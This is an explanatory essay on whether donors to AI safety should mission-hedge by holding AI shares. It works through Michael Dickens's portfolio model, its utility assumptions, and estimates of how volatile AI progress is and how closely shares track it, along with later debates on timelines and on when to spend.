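# Should AI-safety donors mission-hedge AI progress? Michael Dickens's model

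## Mission hedging and the portfolio model behind the question

Donors who want to make advanced AI safer often save part of their money to give away later and invest it in the meantime. In 2022 Michael Dickens, who writes about how charitable donors should invest, asked whether these donors should hold extra shares in AI companies so that they would have more money if AI advances quickly, a strategy called mission hedging. In his Effective Altruism Forum essay "Philanthropists Probably Shouldn't Mission-Hedge AI Progress", he found that under most of the assumptions he tried, the next dollar did more good in a diversified portfolio, bought partly with borrowed money, than in AI shares.

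Mission hedging means holding more of an asset than profit alone justifies, because the asset pays off when the problem a donor works on gets worse. The standard example is a foundation that fights climate change and buys more oil shares than an ordinary investor would. If the world burns more oil than people expect, the shares probably rise, and the foundation has more money when it has more to do. The foundation loses money if the world turns away from oil, but it also needs less.

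### Where the idea comes from

Foundations have mostly either sold their shares in companies they oppose or kept a "firewall" between the investment office and the mission, investing to earn as much as they can for a given risk. The economist Brigitte Roth Tran built the first formal model of this choice in *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?* (2019). She found that a foundation may gain by instead buying extra shares in the companies it opposes.

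The working paper that Roth Tran (2015) circulated under the same title has the mechanics in full. A foundation invests its endowment. Then something happens in the world that moves both the harmful activity and the returns on shares, and afterwards the foundation spends what it has on reducing the harm. Suppose it shifts a little money from asset k to asset j before any of this happens. Its expected utility (how well it does on average across the possible futures) changes by

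a₀ · Cov(U_A, r_j − r_k) + a₀ · E[U_A] · E[r_j − r_k]

Here a₀ is the endowment, r_j and r_k are the returns on the two assets, E[ ] is the average over possible futures, and U_A is the good that one extra dollar does. The second term is ordinary profit, which is the extra return that j earns on average times the average good an extra dollar does. The first term is a covariance, a measure of how far two quantities move together. It is positive when j tends to beat k in futures where an extra dollar does more good. A firewall foundation acts as if this term were zero, so it holds too little of any asset for which the term is positive. A foundation that sells the shares holds even less.

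All of this depends on a dollar doing more good when the problem is bigger. Roth Tran offers two reasons why it might. An advertising campaign may persuade a fixed fraction of smokers to quit, so the same budget helps more people when more people smoke. Or each further bit of damage may do more harm than the one before, as when a species loses the last piece of its habitat rather than the first. A fuller version of the model also includes drawbacks to owning the shares: donors may stop giving to a foundation with objectionable investments, the purchase may help the company expand, and the managers may hate owning the shares. The first drawback does not apply to many foundations, since 64% of the American private foundations in the tax data for 2011 received no donations. The result is also not a general case against divestment. "This is a specific strategy for specific foundations," Roth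 Tran told the American Economic Association (2019), giving a university with no particular climate mission as an example of an institution it would not suit.

Hauke Hillebrandt introduced the idea to effective altruists in a 2018 essay and extended it to other causes, including AI. Donors who fear AI could buy shares in technology companies that may speed up its development, then give the profits to people working on the risks. He thought this was most likely to work if AI improved gradually, which makes sense because donors need time to sell the shares and spend the money.

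Hillebrandt's essay illustrates the strategy's cost with a toy example about climate. A foundation has $1 million. In a mild future with 1 degree of warming, oil shares earn it $10,000, and each $1,000 it spends buys 10 years of healthy life. In a severe future with 4 degrees, the shares earn $60,000 and each $1,000 buys 100 years. An ordinary portfolio earns $50,000 either way. If the two futures are equally likely, the oil shares earn $15,000 less on average but still buy more healthy life, 3,050 years against 2,750. That result depends on Hillebrandt's assumption that a dollar buys ten times as much healthy life when warming is severe. With his other numbers unchanged, the two portfolios tie when it buys four times as much, and below that the oil shares do worse.

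Roth Tran's result gives a foundation a reason to hold more of the objectionable firm than it would under the firewall, but doesn't settle whether that means 1% of the endowment, 5%, or all of it. In the discussion under Hillebrandt's essay, one reader's spreadsheet gave 8.2% in an AI portfolio, based on inputs its maker called fairly arbitrary. Dickens wanted something better, and before he turned to AI he wrote a more general post, "A Preliminary Model of Mission-Correlated Investing".

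### Risk, borrowing and the value of a dollar

The model uses a few terms from finance. An asset's volatility is the standard deviation of its yearly return, or the typical distance between a year's return and the average. An asset with an average return of 8% and a volatility of 18% returns between −10% and 26% in roughly two years out of three. Dickens also applies volatility to things that are not investments, such as AI progress, where it measures how much yearly growth varies.

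Correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how reliably two quantities move together. At 1 they always move together in proportion, and at 0 knowing one doesn't help predict the other. Covariance is the correlation multiplied by the two volatilities.

Leverage is investing with borrowed money. A donor with $100 who borrows $65 and buys $165 of shares has an allocation of 165%, and both gains and losses grow in proportion. Short selling means borrowing a share and selling it. The investor profits if the price falls before they have to buy the share back.

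Relative risk aversion (γ, or gamma) measures how fast the value of an extra dollar falls as a donor gets richer. When wealth doubles, the value of the next dollar falls by a factor of 2^γ. It falls to a half if γ = 1 (logarithmic utility), to about 35% if γ = 1.5, and to a quarter if γ = 2. A donor with a high γ is cautious, because losing money hurts much more than gaining the same amount helps.

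In Dickens's model, the donor can buy two assets. The mean-variance optimal (MVO) asset is the portfolio with the best return for its risk, ignoring the mission. The hedge asset is an investment that moves with the mission target, the quantity the donor wants to hedge, such as carbon dioxide in the air or AI progress. The preliminary model also requires the hedge to have no correlation with the MVO asset, which Dickens achieves by combining purchases with short sales. For climate, the hedge might be oil shares bought with the proceeds of shorting the general market.

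The final portfolio can be simple. In his illustration, the best selfish portfolio is 90% an American index fund and 10% the oil company Exxon Mobil. A donor puts 90% of the money in that portfolio and 10% in the hedge, which is long Exxon and short the index. Combined, these come to 71% in the index fund, 19% in Exxon and 10% in cash, with nothing sold short. The mission hedging is the increase in Exxon from the ordinary investor's 10% to 19%.

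### What the donor is trying to maximise

The donor in Dickens's model has wealth W and faces a mission target b, where more b is worse. Utility is proportional to

−b / W^(γ−1)

with γ above 1. It is easiest to read this as harm left over after the donor has done what money can do. Take γ = 2, so that utility is −b/W. Doubling the donor's wealth halves the remaining harm, and doubling it again halves what is left. Utility climbs towards zero and never passes it, which fits a donor with one mission: nobody can prevent more than all of climate change.

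The value of an extra dollar is the slope of this function with respect to W, which is proportional to b / W^γ. It falls as the donor gets richer, at a rate that depends on γ, and rises in direct proportion to b, the size of the problem.

Dickens defends the proportional rule with the example of carbon removal, where a machine can extract carbon dioxide about twice as fast if the air contains twice as much. But the rule is shaky even there. An expert in carbon capture told him that the cost depends on something more like the square root of the concentration, which would halve the ideal hedge. The same expert thought that a worse climate would also spur invention, which would favor a larger hedge. It is harder to judge whether the rule suits AI, and much of the case for hedging depends on it.

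In this function, the quantity b both makes the world worse and makes money more useful. Jonathan Harris, founder of the Total Portfolio Project, separates these effects in *Mission correlation, more than just hedging*. The gain in expected good comes from having more money when money is more effective, whether those futures are good or bad. If a dollar does most when the problem is already going well, a donor should arrange to have more money in those futures instead. This strategy, called mission leveraging, raises the average outcome while making the good outcomes better and the bad ones a bit worse. Dickens's function rules out mission leveraging by assumption.

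### Deriving the two shares

Let m be the share of wealth in the MVO asset and h the share in the hedge. These shares need not add up to 100%, because the donor can hold cash or borrow. For simplicity, Dickens sets the interest rate on cash and borrowing at zero. The MVO asset has average return μ and volatility σ, and is uncorrelated with the mission target. The hedge has volatility σ_h, the mission target has volatility σ_b, and the correlation between the hedge and the target is ρ.

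The hedge earns nothing on average, which follows from the definitions. If an asset were uncorrelated with the MVO portfolio and still earned a positive return, a purely selfish investor could improve the portfolio by adding some of that asset, so the portfolio would not have been optimal.

Everything in the model is lognormal, meaning that its logarithm follows the familiar bell curve. Economists often assume this for prices, which grow by multiplication. If the donor starts with one unit of wealth and keeps the shares steady by constant trading, the logarithm of wealth after a year has

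mean: mμ − ½m²σ² − ½h²σ_h²

variance: m²σ² + h²σ_h²

The terms subtracted in the first line are the amount by which volatility reduces compound growth. For example, a portfolio that loses 50% has to gain 100% to recover.

The donor wants the average of b / W^(γ−1), the remaining harm, to be as small as possible. A lognormal quantity divided by a power of another is lognormal too, and the logarithm of its average equals the mean of its logarithm plus half the variance. Working that out and collecting terms, the logarithm of the expected remaining harm is

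log E[b] − (γ−1) × { [mμ − ½γm²σ²] + [hρσ_bσ_h − ½γh²σ_h²] }

The donor's choices appear only inside the curly brackets, and m and h never appear in the same square bracket, so the problem splits into two separate ones. Each bracket rises at first as the share grows and then bends back down. The best share is where the slope reaches zero:

MVO share: m = μ / (γσ²)

hedge share: h = ρσ_b / (γσ_h)

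Robert Merton derived the first formula in 1969 for an ordinary investor. Dickens explains in *Should Patient Philanthropists Invest Differently?* that Merton's proof assumes constant relative risk aversion, lognormal prices, returns that are independent from one year to the next, and continuous trading. The second formula is new. Dickens wrote a program to search for the best allocation, noticed how its output changed with the inputs, guessed the formula, and then proved it.

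The hedge share grows with the correlation and with the volatility of the mission target. It shrinks when the hedge asset is more volatile, because a smaller holding then provides the same hedge. It also shrinks as γ rises, because the hedge is a volatile asset that returns nothing on average and puts the donor's wealth at risk in every future where the mission target doesn't move with it. More risk-averse donors therefore hedge less, although one might expect them to want more insurance.

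Neither formula includes the expected speed of AI progress. It appears in the term log E[b], which the donor's portfolio cannot change. Suppose everybody knows that AI will improve by 40% next year. Then a dollar will do more good next year than it does now, whichever shares the donor owns, and there is no slower future to move money out of. Hedging moves money between possible futures, so it can help only when progress might turn out faster or slower than people expect. A donor who thinks AI will progress faster than the stock market expects may well want AI shares in order to make a profit, but a donor with no mission would have the same reason to buy them.

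### A worked example

In this example, γ is 1.5 and the MVO asset returns 8% on average. The MVO asset and the hedge each have a volatility of 18%, the mission target has a volatility of 20%, and the correlation between the target and the hedge is 0.5.

MVO share: 0.08 / (1.5 × 0.18²) = 0.08 / 0.0486 = 1.65

hedge share: (0.5 × 0.20) / (1.5 × 0.18) = 0.10 / 0.27 = 0.37

The ideal portfolio is therefore 165% in the MVO asset and 37% in the hedge, about twice the donor's wealth in all, with the hedge making up 18% of the total. That fraction is the same for every γ, since γ divides both shares alike. It does depend heavily on the other inputs, as the results Dickens tabulates show:

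| Correlation of hedge and target | Target volatility 3% | Target volatility 20% | Target volatility 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.7% | 10.1% | 14.4% |
| 0.5 | 3.3% | 18.4% | 25.2% |
| 0.9 | 5.7% | 28.8% | 37.8% |

*Hedge as a fraction of the total investment, with the other inputs as in the example.*

The 3% column is Dickens's estimate for carbon dioxide emissions, which grow quite steadily. He chose 20% as a deliberately generous figure for AI progress. He concluded from the preliminary model that donors should ultimately take 5 to 20% of their investment risk in mission-correlated assets.

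The hedge matters less than its 18% share suggests. Putting the two ideal shares back into the square brackets gives the value of each holding in guaranteed yearly growth. For this donor, the MVO holding is worth about 6.6 percentage points a year and the hedge about 0.33 points, a twentieth as much. Some hedging is therefore better than none, but a donor who gets the ordinary portfolio right loses very little by leaving out the hedge.

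### The next dollar

Most donors are nowhere near the ideal portfolio. Many hold assets they cannot sell quickly, and others have never thought much about how they invest. Dickens guessed in 2022 that effective altruists would need at least ten years to reach the ideal portfolio. He also thinks a donor should look at the combined holdings of everyone with similar values and ask what would improve the whole. So for AI he asked a marginal question: given what donors own now, where should the next dollar go?

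The two questions can have quite different answers, even with identical inputs. Suppose the donor in the worked example starts with everything in cash. The slopes of the two square brackets show that the first dollar is worth 0.08 in the MVO asset and 0.5 × 0.20 × 0.18 = 0.018 in the hedge, so it is worth more than four times as much in the MVO asset. Each further dollar there adds a little less as the risk builds up, but the hedge becomes the better buy only once the MVO holding reaches 128% of the donor's wealth. Until then, the donor should buy none of the hedge, even though it will eventually make up 18% of the portfolio.

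The same arithmetic explains why Dickens found that, with these inputs, the best hedge for donors who cannot borrow is zero. They can invest at most 100% of their money, and hedging becomes worthwhile only above that level.

For the AI essay, Dickens rearranged the model around a donor who is selling a legacy asset, a concentrated holding that the donor has for historical reasons, such as a founder's stock in the company that made them rich. Each dollar from the sale can go into the MVO asset or the hedge asset. The MVO asset comes in two versions, because Dickens did not expect everyone to share his view of markets. The cautious version is the global market portfolio, a mix of the world's shares and bonds. The optimistic version is a factor portfolio, which leans towards shares with traits that Dickens expects to bring higher returns, such as cheapness and momentum (a recent run of rising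 prices).

The hedge asset is also now a plain basket of AI shares, with no short sale to cancel out the general market, so it earns a return like other shares and tends to rise and fall with them. The problem no longer splits into two separate ones, and Dickens compares the options by computer. His donor starts with half the money in the legacy asset, half in the MVO asset and none in the hedge.

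## How much more a dollar is worth when AI moves faster

In Dickens's main model, the value of an extra dollar rises in direct proportion to AI progress (the linear rule). He called the utility function a weak point in his model and admitted that he had "basically made up" the versions he tried. He warned that a different function could lead to quite different advice.

The rule is harder to defend for AI than for carbon dioxide. Dickens thought the outcome of AI was closer to all or nothing, with transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did) either going very well or killing everyone.

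### All or nothing

Dickens first considered a binary utility function. In this model, transformative AI arrives after an unknown amount of progress. Before then, researchers have to finish an unknown amount of work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Utility is 1 if they finish in time and 0 otherwise.

In this model, an extra dollar matters only if it pays for the last bit of research needed to solve alignment, so its value depends on how likely the research is to end up just short of the requirement. Suppose the donor's best guess is that alignment takes 100 units of research, with the uncertainty normally distributed and a standard deviation of 20. The field will complete 130 units if AI is slow and 110 if it is fast. The true requirement is more likely to lie near 110 than near 130, so a dollar is worth 2.7 times as much in the fast future, and the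 donor should hedge. If the field is less productive and will complete 90 units if AI is slow and 70 if it is fast, the speed-up still reduces research by 20 units, but a dollar is worth 2.7 times as much in the slow future, so the donor should mission leverage instead.

Optimists, rather than pessimists, should hedge, which is odd because hedging sounds like insurance for the worried. If the field will probably fail anyway, faster AI makes success even less likely and the money less useful.

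Dickens dropped the binary function because its answer depends heavily on distributions nobody knows. He also objected that it doesn't match how people think about research, since they tend to believe that the less safety research gets done, the more the next piece is worth. He may well be right about what people believe, but in the example that belief is true only for the donor who already expects success.

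### Drawing ideas from an urn

Dickens alternatively pictured research as drawing ideas from an urn, any of which might solve the problem. Researchers draw the most promising ideas first. If transformative AI comes early, they have drawn fewer ideas, so the next one is still promising. If the donor's money leads to a crucial idea, it is also less likely that someone else would have found it later anyway. Dickens took this second effect to be inversely proportional to the time remaining, which brought him back to the linear rule.

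The first step assumes that ideas get worse at a particular rate. If the hundredth idea is half as promising as the fiftieth, and the fiftieth half as promising as the twenty-fifth, then halving the number of draws doubles the value of the next one. This is the linear rule, and it amounts to assuming logarithmic returns to research, as many people do. If good ideas run out more slowly, faster AI adds less to the value of a dollar. If all ideas were equally promising, it would add nothing, because an extra draw would add the same chance of success however many had come before it.

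The second step adds little to the argument for a donor who expects transformative AI soon. Suppose other researchers would find a given idea after 20 years on average, with the same chance every year. If transformative AI is 40 years away, there is a 14% chance that nobody else finds the idea in time. At 20 years the chance is 37%, so halving the time makes the donor's discovery 2.7 times as likely to matter. But at 4 years the chance is 82%, and halving the time again only raises it to 90%.

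Dickens suspected that a more accurate urn model would make hedging look worse. He thought there was a 75% chance that the linear rule overstates the marginal value of hedging.

### Money that grows until AI arrives

The compound-until-AGI model (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do whatever people can) adds the donor's investments. Each dollar spent has some chance of solving alignment, and that chance shrinks as spending rises. Wealth compounds until transformative AI arrives at an unknown date. The mission target is the inverse of the number of years left.

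Early AI has two opposing effects on the value of a dollar invested today. Suppose investments grow by 7% a year and γ is 1.5. If AI arrives in 10 years instead of 20, the donor has about half as much money by then, so each dollar spent at that point does about 2.8 times as much good. But a dollar invested today also grows to only about half the size. With both effects combined, today's dollar does about 1.4 times as much good if AI arrives in 10 years. Under the linear rule, it would do twice as much good. If γ were 1, the two effects would cancel and there would be no reason to hedge.

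With this function, Dickens found no plausible inputs for which the next dollar should go into the hedge. The exceptions he found were absurd, such as a hedge asset with a volatility of 300%. Under the plausible inputs most favorable to hedging, though, the hedge was only slightly worse than the MVO asset. Yet the ideal portfolio he calculated for the same function, using inputs that leaned towards hedging, held 124% in the MVO asset and 18% in the hedge. Less favorable inputs gave 164% and 6%.

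Both results can be true because, as in the simple two-asset model, the hedge is worth buying only after the donor holds enough of the MVO asset. With the same MVO asset as before and a γ of 2, a hedge that stops helping beyond 18% of wealth becomes a better buy than more of the MVO asset only once the MVO holding reaches about 105% of wealth, compared with 50% for the donor in Dickens's AI essay.

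### Why utility has a ceiling

Effective altruists often assume a γ of 1, which makes utility logarithmic. Dickens rejected this because a logarithm rises without limit, while the probability that AI goes well cannot exceed 100%. Any γ above 1 puts a ceiling on utility. At 1.1 the function still looks nearly logarithmic over a wide range, and doubling the money removes only 7% of the remaining harm. Doubling removes 29% at 1.5 and half at 2.

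To choose a number, Dickens started from an informal literature review by Gordon Irlam, which found estimates between 1 and 4. The lower estimates came from studies of how people behave, which Dickens trusted more than the surveys that gave the higher ones. He also thought that individuals have reasons for caution that philanthropists don't share. Logarithmic returns to research spending would imply a value of 1, and the urn would imply one between 1 and 2. The essay isn't quite consistent about the final choice. Its list of inputs gives 1.5, but an appendix defends 2 as more favorable to hedging.

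### Sixteen percent or tenfold

The effect of the linear rule is quite small. At a volatility of 15%, about what Dickens measured for yearly progress on AI benchmarks, a year that is one standard deviation faster than expected raises the value of a dollar by 16%. If each year's surprise is independent of the last, the uncertainty grows with the square root of time, so a decade that is one standard deviation faster than expected raises the value of a dollar by about 60%.

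In an earlier spreadsheet exchange under Hillebrandt's essay, a reader named Jonas assumed a far bigger effect, with money 10 times as useful in a world with short timelines (where transformative AI comes soon) as in one with long timelines. He also assumed that AI shares would return 20% a year for ten years in the first world and less than the market in the second. With logarithmic utility, the AI portfolio was worth as much to the donor as an extra 2% return every year.

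Dickens replied that the spreadsheet ignored volatility. He gave the market a volatility of 15% and the AI portfolio 30%, with the same average yearly return. The market then compounds at 5% a year and the AI portfolio at only 1.6%. This correction reduced the benefit from 2% a year to −1.1%. But if money were 100 times as useful in the short-timeline world, the AI portfolio would be worth an extra 24% a year even after the correction. Dickens was only about 60% confident that he had set up the calculation properly, but it shows how much the result depends on the multiplier, which was a guess.

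A bad result for a portfolio made up entirely of AI shares doesn't rule out holding a few. Dickens built a solver to find the best mix. It produced the 8.2% figure and changed his mind somewhat. He had suspected that the ideal portfolio contained no hedging because other investments were better. He now gave a 70% chance that it contained some hedging, a 50% chance that it was at least a tenth hedging, and a 20% chance that it was all hedging. He was more doubtful that the next dollar should go to hedging, since effective altruists already seemed to own too many technology shares.

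The linear rule could produce a tenfold gap, but only between extremes. At 15% volatility, it would take one decade that was 2.4 standard deviations fast and another that was 2.4 standard deviations slow, each with less than a 1% chance. Forecasts of arrival dates allow large gaps between less extreme outcomes. The forecasts Dickens used in 2022, from the prediction site Metaculus, centered on 22 years, with a range of about 8 to 59 years within one standard deviation. If a dollar's value is proportional to the inverse of the time left, it is worth seven times as much at the early end of that range as at the late end. But the donor may have to spend the money before most of that uncertainty resolves, and shares can't pay out on information that isn't yet available.

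### Whether late money still buys safety

The analysis so far assumes that a dollar buys the same amount of research whether AI comes quickly or slowly. That may be wrong, because a very fast future could have plenty of money but too little time and too few people. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* argues that experienced researchers who can start today may do the most good by preparing for short timelines, but that it is hard to find good uses for tens of billions of dollars when there is no time to build organizations or train staff. It advises funders to concentrate on futures where AI takes over AI research around 2035 rather than 2027. For an investor, that is an argument for mission leveraging.

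The note also gives rough estimates of how good the future would be if humanity avoids an AI takeover. These are 30 to 50% higher if AI arrives in 2035 than if it arrives in 2027, largely because a very early arrival carries more risk of a few people seizing power. A dollar would have to prevent 30 to 50% more takeover risk in the fast future to do as much good as in the slow one. The inputs are uncertain (one of the two estimators called several of them "illegible guesses"), but a discount of this size would cancel much of the 60% gain from a fast decade under the linear rule.

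Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson take nearly the opposite view of spending late in Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* They argue that donors should spend most philanthropic money during the intelligence explosion, the period when AI systems speed up AI research itself. By then AI workers could replace human ones, so a donor could expand a project without hiring people. They also expect investment returns of perhaps 10 to 100 times before then. MacAskill does worry, though, that learning to give well may take years of real-world experience that AI labor can't shorten.

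Their argument is about spending later instead of now, while hedging is about having more money in futures where AI moves fast than in futures where it moves slowly. A donor could accept their argument and still not hedge. But if the donor has to spend the money by, say, 2035, and only the fast futures have cheap AI researchers by then, a dollar would do more in those futures.

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, modeled a takeoff in which an AI company diverts computing power from its customers to safety research. This lowered the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51% in a dangerous world, and from 25% to 14% in a safer one. The initial risk was three times as high in the dangerous world, but the same budget prevented only about 2.2 times as much risk there (24 percentage points, compared with 11). Gan's model assumes that safety research lowers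 the risk. The computing power in the model belongs to the company, so a donor would still have to find some to buy and a way to get the results used.

Carol N (2026), in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, objected that organizations need calendar time to find out what works and to earn trust. MacAskill had suggested in a draft that a large donor might give away 5% of their philanthropic budget by the end of 2029, but she thought it should be 30 to 50%. A commenter on her essay cited a harsher view from the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who expects late money to arrive when humanity either has already lost or is winning and has plenty of funding. Those are the two tails of the binary function, where an extra dollar changes nothing. Carol N replied that MacAskill worries less about whether humanity survives than about how good the future is if it does, and that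 money might still affect that quite late.

Her other objection weakens the case for hedging the most. Many future donors already have their wealth in AI companies, so if AI shares rise tenfold, their donations will rise too. Pollard (2026) reported in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that the seven founders of the AI company Anthropic have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price. Much of that may go to causes other than AI safety.

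If W in Dickens's function stands for the combined wealth of donors who share the same aims, a fast decade multiplies the value of a dollar by 1.6 because the problem is bigger. But if that decade also leaves those donors with twice the money they would otherwise have had, then at a γ of 1.5 their extra wealth multiplies the value by 0.35. The dollar ends up worth a little over half as much as it would have been without the surprise. The two effects cancel out when the donors' wealth is only 37% higher. Above that, more AI shares would pay out in the futures where money is less useful.

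The same calculation applies if AI does badly. A commenter in Chen (2026), *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suggested that a crash in AI companies might not matter much to safety funders, since funding could be "worth much less in that world". Mission hedging relies on the same intuition. But Chen's example of a crash is a fall of 80%. If donors lost that share of their combined wealth and the danger had not receded, each remaining dollar would be worth 11 times as much at a γ of 1.5. Under the linear rule, AI progress would have to fall below an eleventh of its expected level for a dollar to be worth less than it was before the crash.

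## How volatile AI progress is and how well shares track it

Under the linear rule, a dollar for AI safety does more good in a fast year than in a slow one. Donors can exploit this by holding AI shares only if the fast year comes as a surprise and the shares rise with it. The model therefore has two empirical inputs, the volatility of AI progress and its correlation with the shares. In *Philanthropists Probably Shouldn't Mission-Hedge AI Progress*, Dickens estimated both from the data he could find in 2022. His main figures for volatility ran from about 4% to 20%, and he doubted that a donor could find a hedge with a correlation above 0.5.

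### Substitutes for AI progress

There is no official yearly figure for AI progress, so Dickens used three substitutes. The one with the most data, though the least related to AI, is the revenue of 66 American industries from 1973 to 2013. He measured how much its yearly growth varied, giving large industries more weight, and found a volatility of 17.6%, or 19.9% after subtracting the growth of the whole market. He used every industry because machine learning had only recently become one. Applying these figures to AI means assuming that AI will behave like a typical large industry and that revenue follows technical progress. But a price war between AI companies could easily make revenue fall in a year of record progress.

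His second substitute was performance on benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing AI systems. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had collected scores on dozens of them, from chess to image recognition. Dickens calculated how much performance on each benchmark grew every year, averaged that growth across benchmarks, and measured how much the average varied.

| | 1985–2019 | 2010–2019 | 2015–2019 |
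|---|---|---|---|
| Average yearly growth | 10.7% | 29.6% | 40.6% |
| Volatility | 15.4% | 15.8% | 15.7% |

Progress in the last period was almost four times as fast as over the whole period, but its volatility was nearly the same, so faster progress isn't necessarily less predictable.

The agreement between the three volatilities is only limited evidence that they are accurate, because the periods overlap and the database tracked only chess until 2003. The last period also has just five yearly points. If yearly growth follows a bell curve, their standard deviation of 15.7% is compatible with a true volatility anywhere from 9% to 45%.

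Dickens's third substitute was forecasts from a Metaculus question about when the first artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive, which 363 people had answered by April 2022. He converted each date into a rate of progress by taking the inverse of the years left. If AGI is 20 years away, AI covers 5% of the remaining distance each year. In his table, this rate has a standard deviation of 8.9% across forecasters and 4.3% across time, as the community's combined forecast moved (his text gives 8.6% and 4.1%). The figure across time is closer to what a hedger needs, because shares pay off when beliefs change, whether or not forecasters disagree. For a stricter Metaculus question, the standard deviation was 11.3% across forecasters and only 1.6% across time.

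Dickens called the conversion questionable because it assumes that AI advances towards AGI at a steady pace. It also understates large changes in forecasts. If forecasters cut their estimate of the time to AGI from 20 years to 10, the rate rises from 5% to 10%, a change of only 5 percentage points. But the value of a dollar doubles if it is inversely proportional to the time left.

As a check, Dickens also estimated performance from the size of AI models. Earlier research had found that performance follows a power law, meaning that it is proportional to size raised to a small exponent. With an exponent of 0.05, ten times the computing power improves performance by 12%. Applied to models from 2012 to 2021, that exponent gave a volatility of 7.4%. Using the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) and an exponent of 0.076 gave 9.4%. But one study had found exponents as high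 as 0.35 for parameters, which gave a volatility of 51%.

Dickens attributed the 51% to a small sample and uneven model quality. With that exponent, average growth was close to that in the benchmark data (34% a year against 32%), but volatility was more than three times as high. He trusted the direct measurements more and left the check out of his main estimates. The five figures in his main table average 13.2%, although he gives the average as 12.3%. If AI progress has a true volatility at all, he thought there was a 75% chance that it was at most 20%.

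### Comparing shares with progress

To estimate the correlation, Dickens again started with industries in general, comparing the return on each industry's shares with its revenue growth. The weighted average correlation was 0.21, and it fell to 0.04 after he subtracted the general market from both returns and revenue growth. He thought the second figure was more relevant to a hedger, and a donor with a diversified portfolio already owns the general market. Both figures are below 0.25, the lowest correlation in his preliminary model.

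The comparison may understate the link between share prices and revenue, because prices jump when investors learn that revenue will rise, which can be years before it does. The correlation also varied widely across industries, with a standard deviation of 0.23, so an industry one standard deviation above the average had a correlation of 0.44.

Dickens couldn't test AI shares directly. About a dozen funds specialized in them, but all except one were less than four years old. Large companies like Google did much of the best AI research, but at the time it had little effect on their share prices. He instead compared an index of semiconductor shares with three measures of AI progress.

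| Measure of AI progress | Semiconductor shares | S&P 500 | Semiconductors minus S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks, 2008–2021 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Computing power, 2012–2021 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| Number of parameters, 2012–2021 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

*Correlations with yearly progress. The last two rows convert model size into performance with the exponents 0.05 and 0.076.*

Semiconductor shares seem to have had some link with AI progress beyond the general market. The last column shows correlations for a portfolio that buys semiconductor shares and shorts the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, which is the kind of hedge implied by Dickens's preliminary model. These correlations are about as high as those of semiconductor shares alone. This suggests there was a reason to hedge with semiconductor shares, although Dickens concluded there was none because the S&P 500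 did about as well.

There are too few years of data to be confident in either conclusion. The benchmark comparison has at most 14 yearly points. With 14 points, a measured correlation of 0.17 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.6, by the usual method (Fisher's transformation). The measured correlation of 0.52 comes from about 10 points and is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.9. If the true correlation is 0.17, it would take more than 130 years of data to tell it apart from zero.

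Dickens himself noticed that the S&P 500's correlation with AI progress was unstable, since it turned negative when he started the data in 2012 instead of 2008. In his model, he set this correlation at 0 for the global market portfolio and −0.1 for the factor portfolio, and guessed 0.2 for the legacy asset because effective altruists' old holdings lean towards technology.

Dickens's ceiling of 0.5 for the hedge's correlation with AI progress is a rule of thumb, which he thought was about the best correlation anyone gets between two variables in a messy system. His intuition was closer to 0.4, because the obvious choice of shares gets about 0.2 and he expected them to supply more than half of the achievable correlation. He was 85% confident that no hedge could beat 0.5 without giving up some return.

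A donor could get a higher correlation by paying an investment bank to create an "AI progress swap", a contract that gains value when AI speeds up and loses value when it slows. Dickens expected this to cost too much, because new financial instruments tend to be expensive. In the simple two-asset model, the first dollar in a hedge adds ρσ_bσ_h to yearly growth. If AI progress has a volatility of 15% and the hedge 25%, this is 3.75 percentage points for a perfect correlation and 1.9 for a correlation of 0.5. If the perfect swap loses more than about 1.9% a year, the donor would do better with an ordinary hedge that has a correlation of 0.5 and costs nothing.

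### Gwern's objection

The writer Gwern has argued that easily measured benchmarks are almost useless for judging how close AI is to general intelligence. If so, Dickens may have measured the volatility of something other than progress toward general intelligence.

Dickens replied that a hedge only needs the shares to move with actual progress, and a poor benchmark doesn't weaken that link. He expected share prices to follow actual progress more closely than they follow benchmarks. This would be true if, for example, benchmarks had a correlation of 0.5 with actual progress and the rest of their movement were noise unrelated to share prices. A correlation of 0.17 between shares and benchmarks would then imply one of 0.34 between shares and actual progress.

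The reply doesn't make the volatility estimate reliable. Dickens conceded that if Gwern is right, the benchmarks can't be used to infer the true volatility, and there may be no way to estimate it. The objection doesn't apply to forecasts, but using them requires the awkward conversion from dates to rates.

### Progress since 2022

AI progress has become much faster since Dickens wrote. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), written for METR, which tests AI systems, reports that the time horizon of leading models now doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows tenfold a year. A time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. METR's first estimate, in 2025, was a doubling every seven months, or a little over threefold growth a year. This is strong evidence that progress is fast,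 but if the doublings stay regular, investors can plan on them and volatility is low.

Much of the surprise in AI progress may have come from a single change in trend. The research group Epoch AI fitted several curves to four measures of progress and found that three had sped up. Two straight trends fitted these three best, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for all other models. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Epoch AI dated the change to April 2024 on its combined index of benchmark scores. An investor who missed it could still have followed a fairly regular trend afterwards.

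The break also came at different times for different companies. The blogger nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that OpenAI's models began improving faster in 2024 and Anthropic's only in late 2025. Each company's pace roughly doubled once, so the second break may just be Anthropic catching up with the same technique. A hedge that depends on one company may therefore track that company's progress better than the field's.

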